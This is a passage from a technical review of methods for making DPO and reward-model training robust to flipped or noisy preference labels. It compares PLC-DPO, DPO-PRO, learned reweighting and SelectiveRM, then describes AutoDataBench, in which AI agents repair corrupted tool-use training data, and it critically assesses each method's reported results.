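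PLC-DPO turns this value into three weights that add up to 1. The "clean" weight applies the usual DPO loss, the "flip" weight applies the loss with the label reversed, and the "tie" weight applies a loss that pulls the two scores together. With equal starting weights and all other settings at 1, a lead two standard deviations below average produces a flip weight of 0.96. The method uses ordinary DPO early in training and stays close to it when no weight is much larger than the others.

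To test it, Cho and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared its answers with those of a model that ordinary DPO had trained on the unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 49.4% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 26.9% |

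ROPO filters out doubtful pairs during training. In this comparison, the paper cites different work for the method it calls rDPO, so that method may not be the loss described above.

These figures probably overstate the advantage of PLC-DPO. They come from the Vicuna test set, which has only 80 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 points. Vicuna is also where this model did best with unflipped labels, winning 66.9% of its comparisons, compared with 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH.

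PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of training dataset, model and test set. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. The judge was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge instead, the win rate of a larger Qwen model on Vicuna fell from 76.9% to 61.3%.

The weights are also only a rough guide to which labels are wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. However, PLC-DPO seems to handle ties well. When the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, its lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

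Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which starts from a soft label $q$. It assumes that the true share of votes could lie anywhere within

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where the developer sets $\rho$. Training uses whichever end of this range fits the model's current scores worse, which discourages large score differences on uncertain pairs. With $\rho = 0.1$, a label of 0.5 has a range of 0.34 to 0.66, and a label of 0.9 has a range of 0.81 to 0.99. A label of exactly 1 has no range at all, so for ordinary chosen-or-rejected labels the method is identical to DPO unless the developer softens them first.

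The researchers trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the chosen response in the dataset:

| Labels flipped | DPO-PRO, best of three settings | DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 29.8% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 29.1% |
| 60% | 24.1% | 21.8% | 21.4% |

Dr.DPO is an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole dataset, not just in the labels. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but in their figures it trails both alternatives at 30% noise. With GPT-4o mini as judge, it did best only at 60%. Most labels are wrong at that level, so a cautious method can do better just by learning less from them.

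They also trained a Llama 3 model to write rules for deciding which mothers in a health programme should receive phone calls. DPO-PRO's win rate was 35.3% with the original labels and 63.9% with 30% of them flipped. More noise can't plausibly have improved the win rate so much, so this result is weak evidence for DPO-PRO.

A third approach learns how much weight to give each pair. Earlier methods of this kind usually need some pairs with reliable labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses translation instead. A small network sets each pair's weight from the scores of its two answers. Software translates prompts into Chinese and back, and the network learns weights that make the language model prefer the same answer for the original prompt and the back-translated one.

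They tested the method with Llama 2 on summaries of Reddit posts and on HH. GPT-5.1 compared 800 answers per setting with those of standard DPO. The numbers are wins minus losses, in percentage points:

| Labels flipped | Learned weights, summaries | Robust DPO, summaries | Learned weights, HH | Robust DPO, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47.6 | 32.9 | 44.9 | 25.3 |
| 30% | 52.6 | 41.4 | 60.8 | 32.5 |
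| 40% | 49.5 | 41.1 | 24.0 | 22.1 |

Robust DPO did well here, unlike in PrefCleanBench, perhaps because it assumes that pairs are flipped at random at a single rate, as they were here. The learned weights did better still, but their advantage nearly disappeared on HH with 40% of pairs flipped. There, the network barely distinguished unflipped pairs from flipped ones, giving them average weights of 0.52 and 0.50. For summaries with 20% flips, the weights were 0.72 and 0.33.

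PLC-DPO and the learned weights both rely on signals from the model being trained, so, like the detectors, they can miss mistakes that raters make consistently. For instance, a preference for confident answers also persists when the prompt is translated. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that PLC-DPO's signal can fail when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to reward models. At each training step, it leaves out a fixed share of the examples, choosing those whose labels fit worst with the model's scores for similar texts. It worked best when that share was close to the actual noise rate, so here too it helps to know roughly how many labels are wrong. On HelpSteer with artificial noise added, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063.

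### AI agents that repair polluted data

In instruction data, a developer can also rewrite the faulty answer. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. They took about 40,000 machine-generated examples of tool use, each with a request, descriptions of the available tools and the correct call. They then used software to corrupt some of them in seven ways, such as changing an argument, naming the wrong tool or attaching a call to the wrong request.

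The agents had to find the errors without knowing what kinds there were, then build a training set of up to 16,000 examples. They could delete, repair or add examples, but they had to work through code and a small helper model instead of reading every record. Each agent had 24 hours and up to 20 attempts. After each attempt, a fixed program trained a small Qwen model on the data and reported the model's score.

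| Training data | Main test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corrupted data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Seven agents, average of three runs each | 80.8 to 82.0 | 57.3 to 59.4 |
| Sample of the data before corruption | 81.7 | 60.2 |

On the main test, the agents closed at least 93% of the score gap between corrupted and clean data, and some scored slightly higher than the clean sample. On the hidden test, whose scores they never saw, they closed between 41% and 84% of the gap. Scores on the main test are inflated because the agents could adjust their data to it over many attempts, and the final score is the best of those attempts. The agents could also change the mix of examples, so matching the clean data's score doesn't mean they found every error.

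Feedback was important for some agents. Kimi-3's best run started at 68.1, below the random sample, and reached 82.5 by its sixth evaluation, while Qwen-3.8-Max's best run started at 81.5 and improved by less than a point. GLM-5.2 found that wrong arguments were lowering the score, so it converted numbers stored as text to numeric values but left identifiers unchanged.

Tool calls are easier to repair than most answers, because a program can check whether a call has the arguments the tool's description requires. However, this check misses valid calls that don't do what the user asked.
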